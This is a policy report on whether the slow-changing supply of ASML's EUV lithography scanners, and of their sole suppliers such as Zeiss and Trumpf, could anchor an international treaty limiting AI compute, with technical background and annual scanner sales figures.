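# EUV Lithography Tool Supply as a Long-Term Basis for International Rules on AI Compute

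## What an EUV scanner does and what a treaty would need from it

Chipmakers use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, including those that train and run large AI models. The machine that does this, an EUV scanner, prints with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, and it sells tens of them a year. Because advanced AI depends on these chips, several researchers who have drafted international agreements on AI now list the scanners among the things an agreement should control.

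AI models change within months, but the supply of EUV scanners changes over years. An international rule on AI computing power ("compute") might therefore stay useful as models change if it were based on the scanners.

### Why rules on AI go out of date

The usual objection to a treaty on AI is that states take years to agree on a rule, and by the time it applies the technology has changed. Scholars call this the pacing problem. *The Moral Check* (2026) traces it to David Collingridge, who in 1980 described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Governments can easily steer a technology when it is new, but nobody can foresee its effects then, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change.

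AI capabilities can change substantially within months. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led an index of model capability for about a year from March 2023, and that the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (The Decoder) reports from the same index that first place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A new leader may be only slightly more capable than the last, so the length of the tasks that models can do is a better measure of progress. The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a human needs to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length doubled about every 131 days from 2023 on, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

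Treaties can take many years to enter into force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, negotiated the first binding international agreement on AI. Work began in 2019, and the organisation's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence*. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from member states, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. It was still not in force in October 2026, seven years after work began, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union, which is not a member state of the Council.

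Rules that contain a number go out of date fastest. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that this threshold is fixed, while the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. The Council of Europe took roughly five years to get from a first study to an adopted text, long enough for ten such doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. If the negotiators had set a limit at the 2019 frontier in their first draft and kept it, the limit would have been about a thousandth of the frontier by the time the text was adopted.

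One way around this is to write rules that name no technology. The Council of Europe did this so that its convention would last. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, mentions research that disputes the common claim that law always lags behind technology, on the ground that the EU's data-protection law and its AI Act are both technology-neutral. Such rules are reasonable for duties such as fairness or transparency, but they don't help limit how much compute a state or a company may have, because that limit needs a quantity.

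Negotiators must still choose which quantity a treaty should limit. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio (2026) describes AI as advancing much faster than the rules that govern it. She urges readers to stop thinking of AI as intangible, since it depends on chips, data centres, land, water and electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the same point more precisely. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas computing hardware is physical and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. If some link in that chain changes slowly, a treaty can use it as an anchor, tying its limits to that link and leaving models out of its text.

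The reply is good as far as it goes, but AI capability can still grow quickly when the supply of machines grows slowly. If designers get more computing out of each chip, or programmers get more capability out of each computation, a limit on machines restricts AI less every year even if everyone obeys it. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, makes a more pessimistic version of the objection. It argues that no single regulator controls the capital, fear and expertise behind the AI race, and that governments should concentrate on the most dangerous uses. Whether control over EUV scanners would give a regulator that much power depends first on what the scanners do.

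### From a droplet of tin to a pattern on silicon

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above. A chip factory, or fab, builds many chips at once on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across, and repeats the same steps for every layer. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist. A scanner then projects the image of a mask onto the film. The mask is a plate that carries that layer's pattern at several times its final size. A developer dissolves the resist where the light fell (or, with other kinds of resist, where it did not). Other machines etch away the uncovered material, implant atoms in it or fill the gaps with metal. The fab strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer, which must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

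The scanner prints a wafer one small field at a time. Newport's *Deep UV Photolithography* illustrates the step-and-scan arrangement, in which the mask and wafer slide together past a narrow band of light until one field is complete, and the wafer then steps to the next. An exposure is one pass of one wafer through a scanner to print one pattern, and an advanced wafer needs dozens. The fab uses EUV scanners only for the densest layers and prints the coarser ones on older machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm or more. A scanner's output is therefore a number of exposures, and converting that to a number of chips takes a further calculation.

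An EUV scanner makes its light from molten tin. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a generator fires droplets of tin, about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a far stronger pulse then turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. The source repeats this 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are about 1.4 millimetres apart. The tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each, according to *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, and the plasma radiates over a broad spectrum. A mirror shaped like the inside of a headlight gathers the radiation and filters it for the first time. Flying tin would soon ruin the mirror, so ASML protects it with a curtain of hydrogen, according to Paul van Gerven of the same magazine.

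All gases absorb EUV light strongly, so the light has to travel from the source to the wafer through a near-vacuum. Glass is opaque at EUV's 13.5 nm wavelength, which rules out lenses; IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* gives this as the reason everything in the machine works by reflection. No material reflects much EUV light from a single surface, so manufacturers make the mirrors from alternating, very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and the faint reflections from successive layers reinforce one another. Van Gerven calls the resulting mirrors reasonably efficient.

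After the first mirrors, the light reaches the mask. An EUV mask is itself a mirror with an absorbing pattern on top, unlike a DUV mask, which light shines through. Light reflected from its bare parts carries the image through another set of mirrors, which shrink it and focus it on the resist. Every reflection loses some light, and weaker light slows printing, which is why so much effort goes into the source. According to IEEE, the source in current scanners produces more than 250 watts, enough for more than 170 wafers an hour.

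### How fine a pattern the light can print

Chipmakers accept all this trouble because of one formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML states as

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures the range of angles over which the optics gather light. A wider range captures finer detail in the pattern. The factor k1 covers the rest of the process, such as the resist and how the mask is lit. Engineers can lower k1 with skill and money, but the physical limit for a single exposure is 0.25.

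The best DUV scanners reach an NA of 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. NA cannot exceed 1 in air or vacuum, so these machines hold a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, a technique called immersion. Standard EUV scanners have an NA of 0.33. The table compares the two. The DUV resolution is the one ASML gives for 193 nm light, and the EUV resolution comes from ASML's product text, as reproduced in eTesters' *EUV Lithography Systems*. The remaining columns are calculated.

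| Scanner | Wavelength | NA | Wavelength / NA | Limit at k1 = 0.25 | Resolution in use | Implied k1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm | 36 nm | 38 nm | 0.27 |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm | 10 nm | 13 nm | 0.32 |

The EUV scanner's numerical aperture (NA) is a quarter of immersion DUV's, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter, so at equal k1 it prints about 3.5 times finer. Immersion DUV already operates within a few nanometres of its physical limit and cannot get near 13 nm with a single exposure. EUV still has some room to improve, and ASML's newest model, with an NA of 0.55, gets down to 8 nm.

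The "3-nanometre" or "2-nanometre" in the name of a manufacturing process labels a generation of technology. It matches none of these figures, and no treaty should use it as a measurement.

A legal rule based on this formula would have a gap, because the formula limits a single exposure and a fab can print one dense layer in several. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, by Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es, describes how chipmakers working at 193 nm came to need several masks and many passes for one finished pattern, and presents EUV as a way to remove many of those steps. All three worked for ASML. Their account is plausible on its face, but it is about cost and effort. The physics rules out printing such a layer with DUV in one exposure, but a determined state might still be able to do it in four.

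### Which parts of an AI accelerator depend on EUV

An AI accelerator, the kind of processor that fills AI data centres, is a package of several pieces of silicon. One or more logic chips do the arithmetic. Beside them are stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made from thinned chips of DRAM, the ordinary type of memory. A base with fairly coarse wiring connects the pieces.

The logic chip depends most on EUV. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, chipmakers use the standard EUV scanners for the most complex foundation layers of the 7, 5 and 3 nm generations, and the latest standard model also serves the 2 nm generation. Memory makers adopted EUV later and use it less. ASML lists "leading-edge DRAM" among the uses of its two most recent standard models, but mentions only logic for the model before them. So the newest HBM contains some layers printed with EUV, while older memory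 can be made without it. The package's base and assembly need no EUV.

These are a seller's descriptions of what its products are for. They establish that the leading fabs use EUV in these places, but not that they must. They also show that EUV scanners are only one of several bottlenecks in making a finished accelerator. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging, and that only three firms produce HBM. In a year when memory or packaging is scarcest, a few more or fewer scanners would hardly change the number of accelerators produced.

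### Five tests for an anchor

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute suits regulation. Large amounts of it are detectable, governments can exclude people from it, it comes in measurable quantities, and few firms supply it. Those reasons concern chips and data centres. For a treaty that reaches one step further back, to the machine that prints the chips, they turn into five conditions:

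1. The machine is necessary: nobody can make the regulated chips in significant numbers without it.
2. Inspectors can count it, and can tell where each unit stands and whether it works.
3. Its supply changes slowly, so that no state can greatly enlarge its stock between two reviews of the treaty.
4. It tracks the compute that the treaty is meant to limit, at a ratio the parties can estimate.
5. The states concerned can control it, and are willing to.

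The treaty needs EUV scanners to be necessary only for making advanced chips in large numbers. A laboratory that makes a handful of good chips by some laborious method without EUV does not defeat the treaty, but a fab that makes a million of them does. How many chips it takes depends on how much compute a violation needs, and that amount may shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because the fabs required are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. As the compute needed for a violation falls, simpler fabs will be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the kinds of compute useful for AI could also change. EUV scanners could then lose their importance for AI even if today's accelerators still required them.

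The case for tracking EUV machines instead of chips looks strongest on counting, mainly because efforts to count chips have gone so badly. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist, that researchers have matched only 15 per cent of them to specific buildings, and that about 4.5 million are assigned only to a broad ownership category such as "China" or "other". A treaty body with inspectors and declared inventories would do better than researchers with satellite pictures, but it would still be looking for objects that fit in a suitcase, whereas an EUV scanner fills a room and needs a fab around it.

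EUV took more than two decades to develop, and ASML spent over €6 billion on it in 17 years. A newcomer with a working example to study might move faster, but would be very unlikely to finish within one treaty review period. Scanners already in fabs, however, will keep printing for years, whatever the parties decide about new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, addresses the danger that a state might join, build a chip industry with equipment it could buy as a party, and then withdraw. For that reason, the draft is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips.

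The fourth condition is the most likely to cause trouble. The scanners that print AI accelerators also print processors for phones and laptops, and a fab can shift capacity from one to the other. The ratio of compute to scanners also rises whenever chip designs or scanners improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that the number of scanners grows by 10 per cent a year and the compute from each one doubles every two years. After five years there are 1.6 times as many scanners, and they supply about nine times as much compute annually. The parties to a treaty could handle this by revising the ratio on a fixed schedule, which is a smaller task than renegotiating the limit itself. But no conversion ratio captures how dangerous a given amount of compute is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that better algorithms may sharply reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires, and a cap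 on scanners would not account for that change.

Controlling EUV scanners requires both the power to withhold them and governments' willingness to use that power together. Existing proposals have explored this only a little. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two include export controls on chipmaking equipment, while six provide for tracking chips as fabs produce them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) puts EUV scanners in its first tier of controlled goods, along with design software and inspection tools, and would track them through chain-of-custody records, audits and visits to fabs. The draft treaty on superintelligence would monitor scanners along with memory, logic chips and packaging. Both treat the scanner as one of many controlled items. A rule based on scanners alone would depend more heavily on them and on the few governments that could stop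 a shipment, because a single state that obtained the machines outside the agreement, or learned to build them, would face no other limit.

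## Finding out who can make the machine: ASML, Zeiss and the other sole suppliers

Whether another state could learn to build EUV scanners depends partly on why only ASML builds them today. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV scanners for years before giving up, and American politics did much to determine who won. ASML depends on a few specialist firms, some of which it owns and others over which it has no control. A treaty would have to cover these firms too.

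### How ASML came to be alone

EUV research began in Japan and the United States. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), a history from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT presented early results in 1986. His audience could hardly believe that he had formed an image by bending EUV light, which physicists then classed as X-rays. That year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories took a similar idea to the US government, whose reviewers dismissed it. By the early 1990s, Bell Labs and a US national laboratory had a working demonstration, and from 1994 the Department of Energy funded a national programme.

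When the department cut that funding a few years later, Intel kept the researchers together with its own money. In 1997 it led the effort to form EUV LLC, a consortium that committed $250 million to the national laboratories. Intel agreed to cover all the laboratories' EUV research costs. In return it got access to more than a hundred researchers and the rights to the intellectual property they produced.

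The consortium still needed a company to build and sell the machines. Nikon and Canon led the lithography market, but American chipmakers were struggling to survive Japanese competition, and the US government would not let the consortium license its work to Japanese toolmakers. Intel pressed for ASML instead. ASML joined in 1999, over objections from some US officials. According to VerWey, it promised in exchange to build a factory in the United States comparable to its Dutch one, to use American suppliers for 55 per cent of the components in its future EUV machines, and to share the results of its own European research programme. The consortium's former head later wrote that Japan's exclusion had prevented a competitive market in EUV from developing. In 2001 ASML bought the lithography business of Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography tools and Intel's usual supplier.

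Few people at the time thought ASML had gained anything valuable. A 1997 industry task force had ranked EUV fourth among the technologies that might succeed DUV. Canon invested in a form of X-ray printing until 2001 and Nikon pursued electron beams until 2005, though both also worked on EUV. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted that nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV. ASML shipped its first two prototypes in 2006, and a year later Nikon reported that its own first two would go to Intel and a Japanese joint venture. In 2001 the toolmakers had talked of $15 million to $20 million a machine, but the pre-production model that ASML delivered to Samsung in 2010 cost $120 million. Canon dropped out in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

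ASML was short of cash by then too. In 2012 it offered shares to its most important customers in return for money to finish the work, and Intel committed $4 billion, Samsung $1 billion and TSMC $1 billion. That year ASML also bid $2.5 billion for Cymer, the San Diego company developing the light source. The first production machine shipped in 2013. According to VerWey, Samsung and TSMC began selling chips made with EUV in 2019, 22 years after Intel's consortium began.

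An ordinary competitor is unlikely to repeat this, because it would have to spend billions over many years for a share of a market of tens of machines a year. But a government that wants scanners for its own security doesn't need to make a profit, and Nikon's record suggests that a capable firm can get as far as a trial machine without ASML's help. Nikon lacked customers willing to put in $6 billion and suppliers able to turn a trial machine into one that runs all day.

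### The parts ASML buys

ASML designs and assembles the scanner, but other firms make most of it. VerWey repeats a report that ASML makes only 15 per cent of an EUV scanner itself. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a similar picture, with about 80 per cent of the bill of materials for all its products coming from outside. VerWey also says that an EUV scanner has 5,000 suppliers, which is probably far too high, because ASML counts 5,100 suppliers of every kind and only about 900 of them provide parts for its products.

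Many parts have only one supplier. ASML says EUV components are so complex and specific to the machine that a second source often makes no economic sense. It calls its policy "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means that one firm delivers a part while another knows how to make it. That would protect ASML if a supplier's factory burned down, and it would also mean that more firms know how to make the parts than a list of suppliers shows.

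### Zeiss's mirrors

The clearest case of a sole supplier is Zeiss SMT, the chip-optics arm of the German company Carl Zeiss. In its annual accounts, ASML (2025) says that Zeiss SMT is its only supplier of optical columns for lithography machines and that it is Zeiss SMT's only customer for them. Zeiss can make only a limited number of these columns, and only with its facilities in Oberkochen and Wetzlar, Germany. VerWey's list of suppliers also names Berliner Glas under mirrors, but ASML owns that firm and still calls Zeiss its sole supplier of lenses, mirrors, illuminators and collectors.

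An EUV mirror has to reflect a high share of the light and keep an almost perfect shape. Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age* describes coatings of up to 100 layers, each a few nanometres thick, which reflect up to 70 per cent of the light. Small differences in reflectivity matter because the losses multiply from mirror to mirror. If the light meets ten mirrors on its way to the wafer, 2.8 per cent of it arrives when each mirror reflects 70 per cent (0.7¹⁰), but only 1.3 per cent when each reflects 65 per cent. An imitator whose mirrors were five points worse would get less than half as much light to the wafer, and with the same source and resist would print wafers at about half the speed. Feigl, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOF, reports that the large collector mirrors for one early ASML machine reflected 64 to 65 per cent, and that the coating team had to keep the layer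 thickness correct to within 0.015 nm at every point on a curved surface.

The mirror's shape is even harder to get right. Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were the size of Germany, the highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre. For the newer High-NA scanners, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55, *High NA EUV optics* (Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues, 2021) gives an average error of about 20 picometres (trillionths of a metre), roughly a tenth of the width of a silicon atom. Zeiss grinds and polishes the mirror, corrects it with an ion beam that can remove material a few atoms at a time, and then applies the coating. Between steps it measures the overall shape, the roughness and the reflectivity. Broad bumps distort the image and shift it sideways, smaller ripples scatter light into parts of the pattern that should stay dark, and roughness on the finest scale wastes light.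 The mirror has to be accurate at all of these scales, which span a factor of a million in length.

A newcomer would need measuring instruments before it could make the mirrors, because it couldn't correct errors it couldn't detect. The instruments are interferometers, which compare light reflected from the mirror with a reference wave. Kürz of Zeiss reported in 2004 that the company had six of them running, five in Oberkochen and one in Richmond, and that their results agreed to within 40 to 60 picometres after readjustment. Even so, Zeiss took until 2012 to deliver its first series-produced EUV optics. The step to High-NA was quicker. By mid-2021 Wischmeier and colleagues had polished mirrors with a roughness of 42 to 61 picometres, though the overall shape was only known to be within half a nanometre. Zeiss delivered the first complete High-NA optics in 2023, when it had two decades of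 practice.

A complete optical system for a scanner has more than 35,000 parts and weighs 3.5 tonnes, and Zeiss has filed more than 1,500 patents on EUV. A state could choose to infringe the patents, and could learn something about the methods by reading them. But it would still lack the practice and equipment needed to make the mirrors, so the mirrors are the best reason to expect ASML's monopoly to last.

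A treaty based on scanner supply needs Germany as a party from the start. If the Dutch government alone restricted ASML, German law would still govern what Zeiss could sell and to whom. ASML bought 24.9 per cent of Zeiss SMT's parent company in June 2017. At the end of 2025 it had €1.9 billion in loans and €1.2 billion in advance payments outstanding with the group. It had also bought €4.4 billion of goods and services from the group during the year, nearly nine-tenths of the group's total sales of about €5 billion. Yet ASML states in its accounts for that year that it lacks the power to direct the activities that matter most to Zeiss SMT's results. The two companies' exclusive arrangement is a contract, which they could change.

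### The laser and the light source

The light source has three main makers. Trumpf, a German laser and machine tool manufacturer, builds the laser that hits the tin droplets. ASML's subsidiary Cymer developed the source around it, including the droplet generator, and Zeiss supplies the collector mirror.

Trumpf passes a carbon-dioxide laser pulse of a few watts through a series of amplifiers, which raise its power more than 10,000 times to 40 kilowatts. Zeiss puts the power at 30 kilowatts, which it says is still more than any other industrial laser produces. The laser has to sustain this power because chipmakers want their scanners running around the clock.

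It is less certain that Trumpf has no substitute. Trumpf calls its laser system "internationally unique", and Trumpf (2025) describes its partnership with ASML as exclusive, but both claims come from the seller. VerWey lists only Trumpf and Cymer under lasers, and heise online's *Lithography systems*, a German news report from April 2026, names Zeiss and Trumpf as the suppliers on which ASML's output depends. This is decent evidence that nobody else supplies the laser now, but it doesn't show that nobody else could. Factories have used carbon-dioxide lasers to cut metal for decades, and many countries have engineers who understand them. Three Japanese firms, Komatsu, Ushio and Gigaphoton, joined a national EUV programme in 2002 as makers of light sources. A state with a strong laser industry would probably find the laser easier to reproduce than the mirrors, though it would still take years.

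Trumpf's next EUV laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tonnes, according to Defense and Munitions' *ASML honors TRUMPF for new EUV laser*. Such figures are poor evidence of how hard a machine is to make. VerWey gives 100,000 parts for an entire EUV scanner, less than a quarter of the number reported for the laser alone, so the two figures can't be counts of the same kind of thing.

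Cymer's light source was the last big obstacle to using EUV in factories. According to the trade-fair site World of Photonics, a machine must print at least 125 wafers an hour to pay for itself. In 2014, a year after ASML shipped its first production model, EUV scanners printed ten an hour. After years of work, ASML and Cymer raised the rate above 170, with what VerWey calls critical help from Trumpf. Anyone who copies the machine will probably go through the same slow stage. A state whose scanners print ten wafers an hour would need 17 of them, each with its own set of mirrors, to match one of ASML's.

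ASML completed its purchase of Cymer in 2013, so a rival cannot order the same light source from an independent firm. Cymer is still an American company and ASML still manufactures in San Diego, which gives the US government direct leverage over EUV production beyond whatever it can negotiate with the Dutch.

### Stages and frames

The stages are the moving tables that carry the mask and the wafer. They have to accelerate and stop many times a minute, in a vacuum, while keeping the layers aligned. ASML worked on vacuum stages in its European research programme from the late 1990s. The frames hold mirrors and sensors rigidly in position while the stages move. Zeiss makes the frames for its own optics. Wischmeier and colleagues write that the tooling Zeiss needed just to assemble the High-NA optics contains more than 20,000 mechanical and electronic components.

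VerWey notes that ASML says little about its suppliers, so the public record is thinner here. He lists the Dutch firm VDL Enabling Technologies and ASML's Berliner Glas for wafer handling, and the German firm Hensoldt and ASML itself for the related measurements. VDL also makes the vessel in which the tin plasma forms. Being listed together doesn't show that either firm could do the other's work. Still, firms outside ASML's supply chain could most plausibly make these parts, because Nikon and Canon still sell DUV scanners, which also need stages accurate to nanometres, though not ones that work in a vacuum.

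### What a fab needs besides the scanner

A fab that owns an EUV scanner can't print anything with it until it has masks and resist. The mask begins as a blank, a flat mirror without a pattern. A specialist machine draws the pattern on it, others look for defects, and a thin membrane called a pellicle then keeps dust off the surface. VerWey names the suppliers as of 2024:

| Supply | Firms | Countries |
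|---|---|---|
| Mask blanks | AGC, Hoya | Japan |
| Machines that draw the mask pattern | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare, JEOL | Austria, Japan |
| Mask inspection | KLA, HMI (part of ASML), NuFlare, Lasertec | US, Japan |
| Pellicles | ASML, Teledyne DALSA, S&S Tech | Netherlands, Canada, South Korea |
| Photoresist | JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Inpria (part of JSR), DuPont, Lam Research, Gelest | Japan, US |
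| Machines that coat and develop the resist | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | Japan, US |

Every product on the list has at least two suppliers, so none of them is a monopoly like ASML's. But the list gives no market shares, and firms listed together may make products that only partly replace each other. Blanks look the most concentrated, with two makers, both in Japan. Japanese firms also own four of the seven resist suppliers, and Lasertec of Japan appears three times in VerWey's fuller list, for inspecting blanks, inspecting finished masks and reviewing defects. Japan's government could therefore make it very hard for anyone to use an EUV scanner, even though no Japanese firm makes one.

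For a treaty, these supplies have one advantage over the scanner because they give the supplying states leverage over machines already in fabs. A fab uses resist every day and needs new blanks for every new chip design, so a cut in those supplies would affect even scanners delivered years ago. Maintenance gives similar leverage. ASML has around 10,000 people who keep its machines running, although it warns that customers may do more of this work themselves or hire somebody else for it. The drawback of resist is that it is much harder to count than a scanner, because it is a liquid in bottles. Several firms can also make it, so a state that lost one supplier could try another.

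### Whether one supplier means control

An EUV scanner needs optics from Germany, a light source developed in California and final assembly by ASML in the Netherlands, so any one of the German, US and Dutch governments could stop production. ASML already needs export licences for EUV machines under Dutch and US law. Regulators would have far fewer places to oversee than they would with chips, which pass through thousands of resellers and data centres.

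Any one of the three governments can stop production alone, but keeping it going takes all three, and a treaty may well need production to continue. If states accept a limit on compute partly because they expect a fair share of new scanners, a single government could break that promise by withholding a component for reasons unrelated to AI. Government policy on EUV has changed before. The US government funded the research but stopped within a few years, and it excluded Japanese toolmakers from the consortium because of a trade rivalry that has since faded. A treaty meant to last a decade would have to survive several elections in each supplying country.

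Accidents could have the same effect. ASML lists strikes, fires, floods, cyberattacks and sabotage among the things that could interrupt its suppliers, and says it would effectively be unable to do business if it lost Zeiss's optics for a long period. A fire at Zeiss's plant in Oberkochen would freeze the distribution of machines as it stood that day, even though it would not put any state over its limit. States that already had many scanners would keep their lead, while states still waiting for their first would get nothing and have a stronger reason to build their own. Drafters could reduce the danger by having ASML and Zeiss keep reserve stocks of critical parts or a second site, but each additional site would also have to be guarded and inspected.

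War is a more distant threat to the makers of the scanner's most critical parts than to its users, because Zeiss and Trumpf are in Germany and Cymer is in the United States. But ASML has factories in Taiwan and South Korea, and customers there accounted for just over half of its sales in 2025. Raw materials are another weak point. China has begun to restrict exports of certain minerals, which ASML counts among its risks, so a state outside the group of suppliers has some power over them.

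ASML looks unlikely to become insolvent, with €32.7 billion in sales in 2025, but a strict treaty would raise the risk. Two customers accounted for 38 per cent of its sales that year, and a cap on scanners would restrict its largest buyers. Zeiss SMT would suffer more, as it has no other customer for these optics. ASML has promised to keep Zeiss SMT's cash flow above a minimum under certain conditions and to finance investments beyond an agreed amount, but it can do so only while its own business is doing well. If the parties want the supply to remain under control for ten years, they may have to pay the companies to retain skilled staff and keep half-idle factories open. Otherwise those staff will look for other employers, and some of the offers could come from states outside the treaty.

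Rivals can also acquire knowledge through theft. ASML acknowledges that outsiders and employees have stolen its intellectual property, and that its suppliers face similar risks. It also expects competition from newcomers whose governments want to be self-sufficient, including China's. Stolen drawings can save a rival from repeating some of ASML's mistakes, but the rival would still have to learn how to make a mirror accurate to 20 picometres.

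ASML also owns part of an AI developer, the French company Mistral. It invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 and held 11.1 per cent of Mistral at the end of that year. Inspectors who counted scanners from ASML's records would be relying on a part-owner of a company whose compute the treaty is supposed to limit.

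## Counting the machines made each year and those in use

No public register of EUV scanners exists, so any count has to begin with ASML's own accounts, despite the company's stake in Mistral. A reader can use these accounts to work out how many scanners ASML has sold, to within a dozen or so. It is harder to work out where the scanners are, how long they will last and how many more ASML could build in a year.

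### Scanners sold since 2018

A new scanner can be counted either when ASML ships it from the factory in Veldhoven or when ASML recognises the sale in its accounts, once the customer has taken control of the machine. For a familiar model that has passed its tests in Veldhoven, the two dates are close together. When customers are in a hurry, ASML skips some of those tests, ships at once and recognises the sale only after the scanner works in the customer's fab. It did this often in 2022, when it shipped 54 EUV scanners but recognised sales of only 40. It recognised many of the others in 2023.

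The table below counts recognised sales, which ASML reports every year. The figures for the last two years come from *Financial performance*, a chapter of ASML's annual report for 2025, and the earlier figures come from the annual reports published at the time. Low-NA scanners are the standard type.

| Year | Low-NA | High-NA | All EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 2019 | 26 | 0 | 26 |
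| 2020 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| 2024 | 42 | 2 | 44 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | 48 |

ASML sold 302 EUV scanners in eight years. Sales grew by about 24 per cent a year from 2018 to 2023 and then fell by a sixth. ASML's accounts also include larger totals that are easy to mistake for EUV sales. The company sold 327 lithography systems in 2025, but 279 of them were DUV machines. Another total, 535 systems, includes equipment for measuring and inspecting wafers.

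ASML's quarterly sales allow a rough estimate of how many EUV systems it sold in 2026. Second-quarter EUV sales were €3.8 billion, including one High-NA scanner, according to Benzinga's transcript *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). ASML earned about €11.6 billion from 48 EUV systems in 2025, or roughly €240 million each, so it probably sold about 16 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it sold 113 new lithography systems of all kinds. EUV made up 49 per cent of sales that quarter, according to *ASML’s third-quarter sales hit a record €11.7 billion, up 55%* (2026) from the automated news service AiSeek. If that is a share of machine sales, as in ASML's usual breakdown, ASML sold about 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter.

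Treaty limits should not be based on estimates of machine numbers derived from revenue. In 2025 ASML upgraded many scanners of its newest standard model after delivery, so a substantial part of what customers paid for EUV was recorded as income from the installed base (machines already at customers' sites). Revenue can therefore change while the number of machines stays the same. Sales also vary between quarters. ASML expects €14.2 billion to €15.2 billion of sales in the last quarter of 2026, after €11.7 billion in the third, so a large share of the year's scanners will probably arrive at the end of the year.

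### The target ASML missed

In November 2022, ASML told investors that it would raise its annual capacity to 90 Low-NA scanners by 2025 or 2026 and 20 High-NA scanners by 2027 or 2028. It sold 44 Low-NA scanners in 2025 and expects to ship about 65 in 2026. Using the Low-NA capacity target as a forecast for 2025 would have overestimated sales by a factor of about two.

Most of the shortfall came from weak demand. ASML (2024) reported only €2.6 billion of new orders in the third quarter of 2024, including €1.4 billion for EUV, enough for six or seven scanners. ASML (2025) reported €5.4 billion for the same quarter a year later, and ASML (2026) reported that full-year orders rose from €18.9 billion in 2024 to €28.0 billion in 2025. In early 2025 the AI boom was still helping only a few of ASML's customers, while makers of chips for phones and personal computers were buying little. Chipmakers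 also needed fewer machines for the same work, since the newest standard model prints 230 wafers an hour, up from 160 for its predecessor.

The alternative explanation is that ASML could not have built 90. This is hard to reconcile with chief executive Christophe Fouquet's statement to analysts in July 2026 that ASML could reach about 110 Low-NA scanners a year in its existing cleanrooms. Space was therefore not the obstacle in 2025. But ASML also needs parts and trained people to build scanners, and it has little reason to pay for either while orders are low.

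Weak demand for ASML's machines in one year can limit how many it is able to build in the next. During 2025, ASML was preparing for much lower demand for its older immersion DUV scanners. Demand then recovered, and its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in April 2026 that ASML had made a slow start to the year as a result. The same thing seems to have happened with EUV, on a larger scale. ASML had capacity for more than 65 Low-NA scanners in 2026, but it had sold just over 40 a year in the previous two years.

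Past sales are therefore a poor measure of what ASML can build. A treaty freezing output at the 2025 figure of 44 would have held it a third below the level ASML reached a year later.

### What ASML now plans

ASML raised its plans at almost every opportunity in 2026. The scanner figures below are for Low-NA machines. ASML is studying the 2028 levels but has not promised them. The last column gives ASML's forecast of its total sales for 2026.

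| Date | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Sales forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | – | – | €34–39 billion |
| April | at least 60 | at least 80 | – | €36–40 billion |
| July | about 65 | about 85 | about 110 | €43–45 billion |
| October | – | less than customers want | more than 110 | €44–45 billion |

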